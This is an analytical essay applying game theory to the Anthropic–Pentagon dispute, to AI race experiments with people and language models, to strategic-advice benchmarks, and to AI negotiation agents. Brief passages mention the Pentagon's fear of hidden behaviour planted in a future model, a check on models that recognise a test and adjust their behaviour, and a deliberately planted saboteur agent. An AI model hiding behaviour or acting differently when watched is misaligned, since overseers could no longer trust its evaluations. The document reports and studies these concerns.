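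The Pentagon carried out its threat anyway, possibly because other suppliers were watching. If punishing Anthropic makes later suppliers more compliant, and the Pentagon values that at more than 20, the threat is credible after all. Before the deadline an official had told Axios, in a remark quoted by Scientific American, that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. The appeals court's majority found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its public advocacy. Both findings are compatible with a wish to deter others, but they differ on whether the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public statements about it.

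It is also possible that Hegseth sincerely thought Claude was dangerous. If so, the Pentagon would have seen no downside to designating Anthropic, and the ultimatum would have been a warning of what it meant to do anyway. The record fits this explanation less well, because Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo of 2 March but described a deal as very close on 4 March.

A threat also works only if the target believes that giving in will prevent the harm. Judge Lin read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the terms on 27 February, because officials would still have feared that it might secretly alter its models. If Amodei had expected that, he would have had little reason to sign. But lawyers wrote the filing months later, and Hegseth had presented the designation as something Anthropic could avoid.

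Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The threats were compatible in bargaining because the Pentagon needed to carry out only one. But in court, Judge Lin took the threat to compel supply as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

In Nash's model, Anthropic weakened its own bargaining position by offering a smooth handover, which reduced what the Pentagon would lose without a deal. But the offer helped in court because it made the company look less like it was trying to coerce the military.

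### Hidden limits on what each side would accept

Threats explain who gets more from a deal, but not why Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to reach one. One possible reason is that neither side knew how much the other would concede.

Suppose the Pentagon offers Anthropic money or other concessions to drop its two limits. Dropping them would mean some loss for Anthropic and some gain for the Pentagon. Each amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own. The Pentagon submits an offer and Anthropic submits a demand at the same time. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they make a deal at the midpoint between the two.

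Each side has reason to exaggerate, because doing so improves the price it gets. In the best-known equilibrium, Anthropic demands two-thirds of its cost plus 25, and the Pentagon offers two-thirds of its value plus about 8. If the cost is 50 and the value is 60, Anthropic demands 58, the Pentagon offers 48, and they miss a deal that could have left both better off. They reach a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so about 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail.

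A cleverer procedure would not solve this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that, when the parties are unsure whether a worthwhile deal exists and either can refuse, no procedure secures every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises it. A procedure could remove the incentive to lie by charging the Pentagon Anthropic's true cost of 50 and paying Anthropic the Pentagon's true value of 60. Neither could then improve its price by exaggerating, but someone else would have to supply the missing 10. In this example, no procedure without a subsidy produces a larger average gain than the simple two-figure procedure.

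In February, each side had reason to doubt the other's resolve. Anthropic had already given up most of its limits, so the Pentagon could reasonably suspect that it would give up the last two. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had never applied this label to an American company and that Hegseth admired its product. Each may have expected the other to back down. By 4 March, Anthropic had refused at great potential cost and the Pentagon had carried out its threat, so each knew much more about the other's resolve. Michael thought a deal was close at that point, as one would expect if uncertainty had been the obstacle.

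Hidden information is a weaker explanation for what happened before and after. The theorem does not apply if both sides know that some deal benefits them both. For two years, both had preferred the old contract, with its limits, to no contract. Hegseth's January order changed that by making any exception for Anthropic a precedent for other suppliers. Uncertainty also does not easily explain why the two sides had still not agreed more than eight months after the designation, although each may have hoped to win in court.

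### Promises that cannot be trusted later

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is hidden information. Another is that a state may refuse a good settlement because it can't trust the other side to keep to it once circumstances change.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that intention were certain to last, the two limits would not block anything the Pentagon planned to do, and Anthropic would not need them. But officials can change their minds or leave, and Congress can change what is lawful. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and it cannot alter or shut down a model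 it has delivered.

A written limit would protect Anthropic only a little, because the company would seldom learn of a breach. It might still give the Pentagon's own lawyers grounds to object and a whistleblower a rule to cite. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon wanted the uses it said it did not want, or only wanted to keep the option of them.

The Pentagon had a similar worry about Anthropic. Its lawyers dropped the claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might build hidden behaviour into a future version. A contract can forbid hidden behaviour, but that doesn't make it easy to detect. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear an unpredictable model from a supplier with its own rules. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and that there was no record of this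 distrust before the dispute became public.

Distrust of the other side's later conduct explains well why Anthropic wanted a clause instead of an assurance. It explains the Pentagon's demand less well, because a contract without limits would not have removed any fear officials had that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its models.

### Matters of principle

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some issues cannot be divided, as when two heirs want the same throne. He doubted that this causes many wars, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or by giving way on something else.

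Military uses of an AI model are easy to divide into permitted and prohibited ones. Anthropic accepted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work, and Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracies. The right to decide which uses to permit was much harder to share. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, while Anthropic held that giving up its limits on use "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

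One attempt at compromise made this worse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to a limit. Exceptions would have made the limit less restrictive, but having to ask for them confirmed the Pentagon's fear that a company would have to approve its operations. An exception agreed in advance, for conditions the military could check itself, might have avoided confirming that fear.

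The OpenAI deal suggests that the Pentagon would accept some restraints if they did not look like a supplier's veto. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the "safety layer" restrains the Pentagon. Amodei thought it restrained very little, but he was a competitor writing on a difficult day and may have been biased.

### A collision or no deal to make

The dispute resembles a game of chicken in which both players committed themselves not to swerve. Hegseth did so by setting a rule for all contracts and a deadline. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines", gave a newspaper interview on the subject in February and said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demands. After that, neither man could yield without backing down in public.

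However, neither side had made it impossible to back down. Hegseth's post of 27 February ended with "This decision is final", but five days later his under secretary was still exchanging drafts.

On another reading, no contract was acceptable to both. Suppose that without a deal, the Pentagon gets 60 from other suppliers' models and Anthropic gets 0. Claude with the limits is worth 50 to the Pentagon and 5 to Anthropic, while Claude without them is worth 65 to the Pentagon and −10 to Anthropic. Either contract is worth 55 in total, less than the 60 they get without a deal, so no payment between them could make both better off. The Pentagon could still get Claude without the limits by threatening a designation. If the designation would leave Anthropic at −40, the company would do better to sell without limits at −10, although it would be worse off than if the talks had never begun.

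The two readings differ on what Anthropic wanted most to avoid. In chicken, it would rather give way than have the Pentagon carry out its threat. On the second reading, it would refuse even if it were certain the Pentagon would do so, unless the threatened harm were large enough. Amodei refused after Hegseth had spelled out the threat, and he still defended both limits after the designation. That favours the second reading for Anthropic, unless he expected the courts to block the measures.

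The evidence on the Pentagon points more towards a game of chicken. If the Pentagon had found the contract unacceptable, it could have bought elsewhere, as Judge Lin said it was free to do. Instead, it invited Anthropic back to talks a week later. Other models were apparently not a full substitute. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

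The positions may have moved further apart since then. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits described in Anthropic's account and in the California ruling. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, or the dispute may have been wider than Anthropic says.

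The draft contract of 4 March would be the most useful evidence for settling the matter. If it kept both limits in some form, the Pentagon was ready to concede, and the two sides came close to a deal before their public quarrel spoiled it. Amodei wrote the next day that they had discussed ways to serve the Pentagon while adhering to the two exceptions, which suggests that Anthropic's version still included the limits. Michael did not say in his email whether his version did.

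## People and language models playing race and dilemma games

Outsiders do not know what the Pentagon or Anthropic would have accepted in their talks, so if a theory seems to fail there, the cause may be a wrong guess about the payoffs. In an experiment, researchers choose the payoffs and explain them to the players, which makes it easier to tell whether the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

Two 2026 studies use the same game about an AI race, one with people and the other with language models. In another 2026 study, language models give advice in stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and other standard games.

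### The race game and its equilibria

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Two Safe players earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6, so a player earns more in each round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player does.

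The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or both get 50 if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The same rule applies to tied players, but a player who finishes behind faces no risk of a setback.

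Fernández Domingos and Han solve a simple version in which each player picks one action and keeps to it. The table gives a player's expected points, where p is the maximum risk.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Unsafe is the best response to Safe if 121.6 × (1 − p) is more than 59, so p must be below about 0.515. Unsafe is the best response to Unsafe if 68 × (1 − p) is more than 5.4, so p must be below about 0.921. When p is below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, both choosing Safe is also an equilibrium, and above 0.921 it is the only one.

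Two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe players once p is above about 0.132. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.132 and 0.515, and a stag hunt when p is between 0.515 and 0.921. The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players expect 61.2 points each and two Safe players expect 59. The other two levels are both stag hunts, but they differ greatly in how much a player must trust the rival. At 60 per cent, Safe is the better choice only if the player thinks the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to be Safe. At 90 per cent, that threshold falls to 3 per cent.

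The analysis changes when Fernández Domingos and Han let players respond to each other, by adding two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice. One starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play Unsafe once, then Safe in every later round, and win by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, playing Unsafe in one of the nine rounds carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the prize from 50 to 100.

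With all four strategies available, both players play Unsafe throughout in the equilibria at 10 and 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to start Safe and copy each other, so they stay Safe. This strategy does well against an Unsafe rival because the player using it falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up and so never faces the setback. That player keeps about 16.6 points, while one who matched the rival from the start would tie and expect only 6.8.

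### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on their choices. The 100-point prize was worth £2. After each round, they saw both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. One caption in the paper reverses this difference. The equilibrium prediction is least accurate at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, where it predicts Safe play. At that maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time had an even chance of losing everything.

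The researchers preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and those who had picked riskier gambles before the race were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent condition after seeing the first results. More than two-thirds of its participants were South African, compared with less than a quarter at 60 per cent. The difference between the conditions is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond weakly to the size of the risk than that they respond in the direction theory predicts.

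The paper's title refers to a pattern the researchers found afterwards, when they analysed how each choice depended on the previous round. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect of position was smaller and less consistent. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. It disappeared after a player's own Unsafe choice, when, if anything, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

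The experiment therefore does not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, because the two players in a pair share a history. The estimated effect of the rival's last choice is less than half as large in their preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

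Copying a rival's moves is still a sensible way to play a repeated game, and earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma often found people doing it. To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han model a population whose members copy strategies that earn more, which is close to what Nash called mass action. In the version that best fits the participants' choices, players copy very haphazardly, switching to a strategy that earned 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time. Equilibrium describes where such a population would end up if its members reacted strongly to payoffs, but these participants did not.

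### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They call these frontier models in the title, but only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the larger models on offer. The others were small or inexpensive versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 families.

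The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The prediction comes from the population model whose members react strongly to payoffs.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
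| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

None of these models behaves as predicted. The Gemini models at least become more careful as the risk rises, while GPT-5-nano is careful at every risk level, including the level where both players would earn slightly more by choosing Unsafe.

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the level of risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent risk and almost never at 90 per cent. Its overall rate in the first five rounds was 33 per cent, which implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60 per cent either. In the simple version of the game, these choices form the equilibrium that is best for both players at each level of risk. Opus 5 may have worked out this equilibrium, or it may have treated 10 per cent as an acceptable risk and 60 per cent as too high. Playing against a copy made it easier for the model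 to reach a good equilibrium because both sides tended to reason alike, whereas people had to guess what a stranger would do.

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but players with similar averages can play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Opus 5's into two. This difference is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the human sample is 340 different people, while 60 games by one model given the same instructions are more like one person playing 60 times.

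Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Theoretical models differ on whether more competitors make a race less safe. These results are only weak evidence on that question, because adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point a round with two players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

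Instructions affected the models' play far more than the number of rivals did. Changing the prompt's description of the company executive's willingness to take risks from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. Pham and colleagues conclude that such a description works as an instruction rather than revealing a preference the model already had.

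They also checked whether a model understood the game, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent. When they presented the same game through eight stories, the model's rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33 per cent. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories then changed the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.

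A player who understood the game would make the same choice whichever letter meant Safe. The seven models may well understand it better than Qwen2.5-7B does, but nobody gave them the same test. GPT-5-nano's caution, for example, could come from weighing the risk or from avoiding an option labelled "unsafe".

### Stories built on standard games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) test language models on a much wider range of games, each played once. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties making strategic choices and matched each to the standard games it might fit, three on average. For each match, it wrote a story from both players' points of view and a table of payoffs that the tested models do not normally see. It then graded the stories for realism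 and fit with the game, and 1,535 passed.

In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

Cobben and colleagues asked 15 models for such recommendations, with each model advising both sides. On average, the result had the highest total payoff for the two players 61 per cent of the time, but this rate varied widely between games.

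| Game | Stories | Highest total payoff reached | Is that outcome an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | No |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Mostly not |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | Yes |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | Yes |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | Yes |

In the coordination game, the players only have to make the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option. The models matched in this game about as often as if they had chosen at random. In the no-conflict game, the same action is best for each player, whatever the other does.

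The figure for chicken depends partly on the payoffs that GPT-5.1 made up, because the total payoff is often the same whether one player gives way or both do. When the researchers redrew the payoffs without changing their order, the average score across all games fell by 8 points, entirely because of chicken.

Whether the jointly best outcome is an equilibrium is a poor predictor of whether the models reach it. In the dilemma, no player cooperates in equilibrium, yet Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini all cooperated about 28 percentage points less often in the stag hunt than in the dilemma, although cooperation is the best response to a cooperative partner only in the stag hunt. They may have been giving cautious advice, since going alone is the safe option in a stag hunt. The stories for the two games also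 differ in content, so the game may not be the only cause of the gap.

### What changed the models' choices

The models played much closer to the equilibrium prediction when given the payoffs. Adding the numbers to the dilemma and chicken stories lowered the rate of jointly best outcomes by 10.6 points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the dilemma stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time on average. They cooperated in fewer than one in ten cases, compared with nearly half when the same games were presented as stories.

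Just shuffling the order of the options in the coordination game lowered the models' performance by 10.5 points, because many had been matching by choosing whichever option came first.

The researchers then added one of five arrangements to the prompts of six models. A binding contract had the smallest effect, raising the average rate of jointly best outcomes by 3 points. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised it by 31. The size of the mediator's effect is hard to interpret because a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to follow a recommendation to cooperate. The improvement may mostly reflect how readily models follow advice in a prompt.

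In chicken, two of the arrangements increased crashes, from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. Both sides were told that the other would swerve, and models given this assurance often went straight, which is the best response. When a commitment is designed for AI systems, announcing that one side will give way therefore helps only if both sides know which one it is.

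### What these tests can show

A language model was probably trained on many textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and a bare payoff table closely resembles them. A model that defects when shown such a table may have reasoned from the payoffs or only reproduced the standard answer. The stories avoid game theory vocabulary, but each must still be recognisable as its game to be a valid example. Two people who read 30 of the stories without the payoffs agreed on which game 26 of them represented, so a capable model could plausibly identify the game too.

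Cobben and colleagues checked whether models recognised that they were being tested. Another model read the reasoning of ten of them and found signs that they had recognised the test and adjusted their behaviour in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would miss anything a model did not write down, and a model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma without suspecting a test.

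The studies also probably did not capture the players' full payoffs, which in game theory include everything a player cares about. The people in the race played for money, but some may also have wanted to win or to treat the other player fairly, and the researchers measured only their attitude to risk. The models played for numbers in a prompt. If a model recommends limits on autonomous weapons because it gives weight to the rival state's welfare, it may not be in a prisoner's dilemma by its own values, and its cooperation is not evidence against Nash equilibrium.

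For the same reason, "failure" is a debatable word for the 39 per cent of cases in which models missed the jointly best outcome. In each story, the model advises one side. That side does better by defecting in a one-off dilemma, and many clients would expect such advice. Others would want an adviser that also considered the harm to everyone else. The benchmark measures how closely a model resembles the second kind of adviser, but it doesn't show which kind a model should be.

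Models and paid volunteers also differ from AI companies, which have months to decide, staff who disagree, and rivals they will meet again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race game is short and stylised, and that a setback in it hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident at a real developer could also harm its rivals and the public. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

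Cobben and colleagues defend simple games by arguing that we learn something important when a model misses the jointly better outcome even in these. They expect similar results in versions with more players, but not necessarily in repeated games, where reputation can sustain cooperation. Developers meet repeatedly, so the results may not apply to most of the race between them.

The results are more useful as evidence about the models, because people ask them for advice on strategic decisions. Findings about a particular model may not last long, since Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were no longer available when Cobben and colleagues repeated their tests. Sensitivity to wording will probably outlast any one model's score, because it appeared in models from several developers. An official who describes a dispute to a model in words may get advice to cooperate, but may get the opposite advice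 after adding a table of payoffs.

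## AI agents that buy and sell for people

An AI agent makes and accepts offers itself, so its owner can't ignore the result the way a person can ignore a language model's advice about a negotiation. Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

Bargaining theory predicts that rational, well-informed parties agree at once, waste nothing and divide the gain according to their patience and what each would get without a deal. An agent can match some of these predictions and miss others, so a single score is a poor measure of how well it bargains.

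### Four measures of a deal

Suppose a seller will take no less than 40 for a desk and a buyer will pay no more than 100. A sale creates a gain of 60, whatever the price. At a price of 70, each side gets half the gain, and at 90 the seller gets 50 of the 60.

The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. A high rate is good only when a deal can benefit both sides. If the buyer valued the desk at 30, any sale would leave at least one side worse off, so a good agent would refuse to trade.

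Pareto optimality doesn't determine how the sides divide the gain, since every price from 40 to 100 is Pareto optimal. It becomes a useful test of agents when they negotiate over more than a price.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests two agents by having them divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent values good A at 2 a unit and good B at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. Each agent gets a value of 200 if it takes all of the good it prefers, but only 150 if they split both goods evenly.

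The two small Llama models in the experiment reached agreement in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, but their combined payoff in those agreements averaged only 75 to 84 per cent of the maximum. Without a set format for offers, they got about 75 per cent, the same as an even split would have given them. Because the experiment used two weak models and only 30 trials per condition, it is better evidence that agents can agree on a wasteful deal than that they usually do. Combined payoff is also an imperfect guide to Pareto optimality, because the total would be 300 both for an even split and if one agent took everything, and the second outcome is Pareto-optimal.

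The remaining measure is how much value a deal loses through delay. If it loses a tenth with each round of waiting, a gain of 60 in the first round is worth less than 44 by the fourth.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which AI agents did all the bargaining. The company recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone.

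Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

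Many objects sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices that different agents got for the same object. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

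The owners' instructions mattered less. Some people told their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, no significant effect remained, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, because people chose their own instructions, while models were assigned at random.

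Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. However, deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out to about 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Even if two-thirds of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample of 28 would usually be too small to show a significant difference.

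The survey therefore doesn't show that people can't tell the difference. But people outside the experiment would have less information to judge by, since an ordinary customer never sees what price another agent would have got for the same bike.

A stronger agent mostly moved money from one side to the other. If both buyer and seller switch from Haiku to Opus, their effects on the price nearly cancel, and the estimated price rises by only 23 cents. People with Opus also made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. But the real all-Opus market produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199, so there is no sign that giving everyone a stronger agent increases trade.

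Suppose the better agent cost $1 more per deal. Each person would still want it, whichever agent the other side used, because it would improve their price by more than $2. But if both sides bought it, the price would hardly change, and both would be worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the company selling the agents would collect the extra $1 from each side.

Project Deal was Anthropic's pilot of its own product, and the participants were employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the company's estimates would overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining. Prices and numbers of deals also don't measure how much people valued the goods they received. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

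### Why a high deal rate hides the loss

Researchers who invent the payoffs know exactly how much a deal is worth. Liang and Xu had agents negotiate a supply contract that sets how many units a buyer takes and how much it pays in total. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and retails at 60. The buyer knows whether demand is high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both know how quickly each side's payoff shrinks with every round.

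The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to players who have private information and must also update their beliefs sensibly from the offers they see. If the buyer makes the first offer, they agree in the first round. If the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in the second round.

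The table compares this benchmark with 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations. In these, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of itself.

| Measure | AI agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gain after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

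Including losses from delay, the agents lost 33.8 per cent of the possible gain. Delay caused 29 percentage points of this loss. Agreeing on the wrong quantity caused another 2.9 points, and contracts that lost money for one side caused 0.6. Failed negotiations, the only kind of loss reflected in a deal rate, caused 1.1 points.

When each side valued a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now, the agents took 3.39 rounds on average to reach a deal. That delay reduced the deal's value to about 78 per cent of the original, not counting any loss from mistakes in its terms. The loss from delay was larger when one side was less patient.

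Stronger models also lost much of their gain to delay. The companies' top models averaged 3.25 rounds and secured 98.9 per cent of the gain before losses from delay, while the weakest group averaged 2.75 rounds and secured 91.0 per cent. After those losses, both groups kept about 65 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7 per cent to 50.8 per cent because it took longer than any other model.

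A firm may not lose real money this way, since two extra rounds of messages between computers may take only seconds. Liang and Xu therefore treat the cost of delay as a stress test, and the 66.2 per cent is best read as a measure of how well the agents pursued the goal they were given. The figure would be closer to a real loss if a manager had to approve every offer.

The deal rate also counts agreements that an agent should have refused. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the weakest group of models went against their instructions and accepted contracts that lost money for one side. The top models never did. A firm that uses a cheap model can catch most of these mistakes with a simple program that calculates the profit before anyone signs.

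### Five parties and a saboteur

Two-party negotiations over a single contract may make agreement look easier than it is. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had groups of five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects. Each project had five issues to settle, such as budget and location, and a proposal needed four of the five votes. One agent in each group secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but the other four could always have passed a deal that suited them all without its vote.

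After each negotiation, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness and carried the scores into the next. By the fifth project in the main setting, they ranked the saboteur last in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement, and between 47 and 64.5 per cent of negotiations still ended without a deal.

The agents did better when the researchers also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. Agreement among agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast rose by 9 to 23 percentage points, compared with agents that had no scores. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur at least as well as the Grok agents but gained much less. The same explanation did not reliably help when the researchers replaced the scores with uninformative numbers.

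Deals failed partly because some honest agents rejected acceptable terms, expecting the saboteur to block the deal anyway. The saboteur could not block a deal alone, so the honest agent's own vote made it fail. This expectation is self-fulfilling, as in a stag hunt. Other agents rejected acceptable deals because many rounds remained in which they might get better terms.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on these two models because they had room to improve. Some of the other models agreed far more often, but sometimes to bad deals. GPT-5.4 Mini, with its reasoning switched off, reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of negotiations, but in 67.8 per cent a party accepted less than it would have had without a deal.

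### Why one agent gets more than another

Researchers need an opponent that treats all agents alike to compare their shares of the gain fairly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a simulated one for their benchmark, TERMS-Bench. Each of 13 models negotiated a price with it 1,800 times. The researchers could see the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude, but the models could not.

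Most of the models closed nearly every worthwhile deal, but their shares of the gain differed widely. Among models with a deal rate of at least 97 per cent, the average share ranged from 52 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model, at 99.9 per cent, while Claude's was 99.3 per cent. A crude rule that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining bargaining room with every offer matched Doubao's deal rate and got 39 per cent of the gain.

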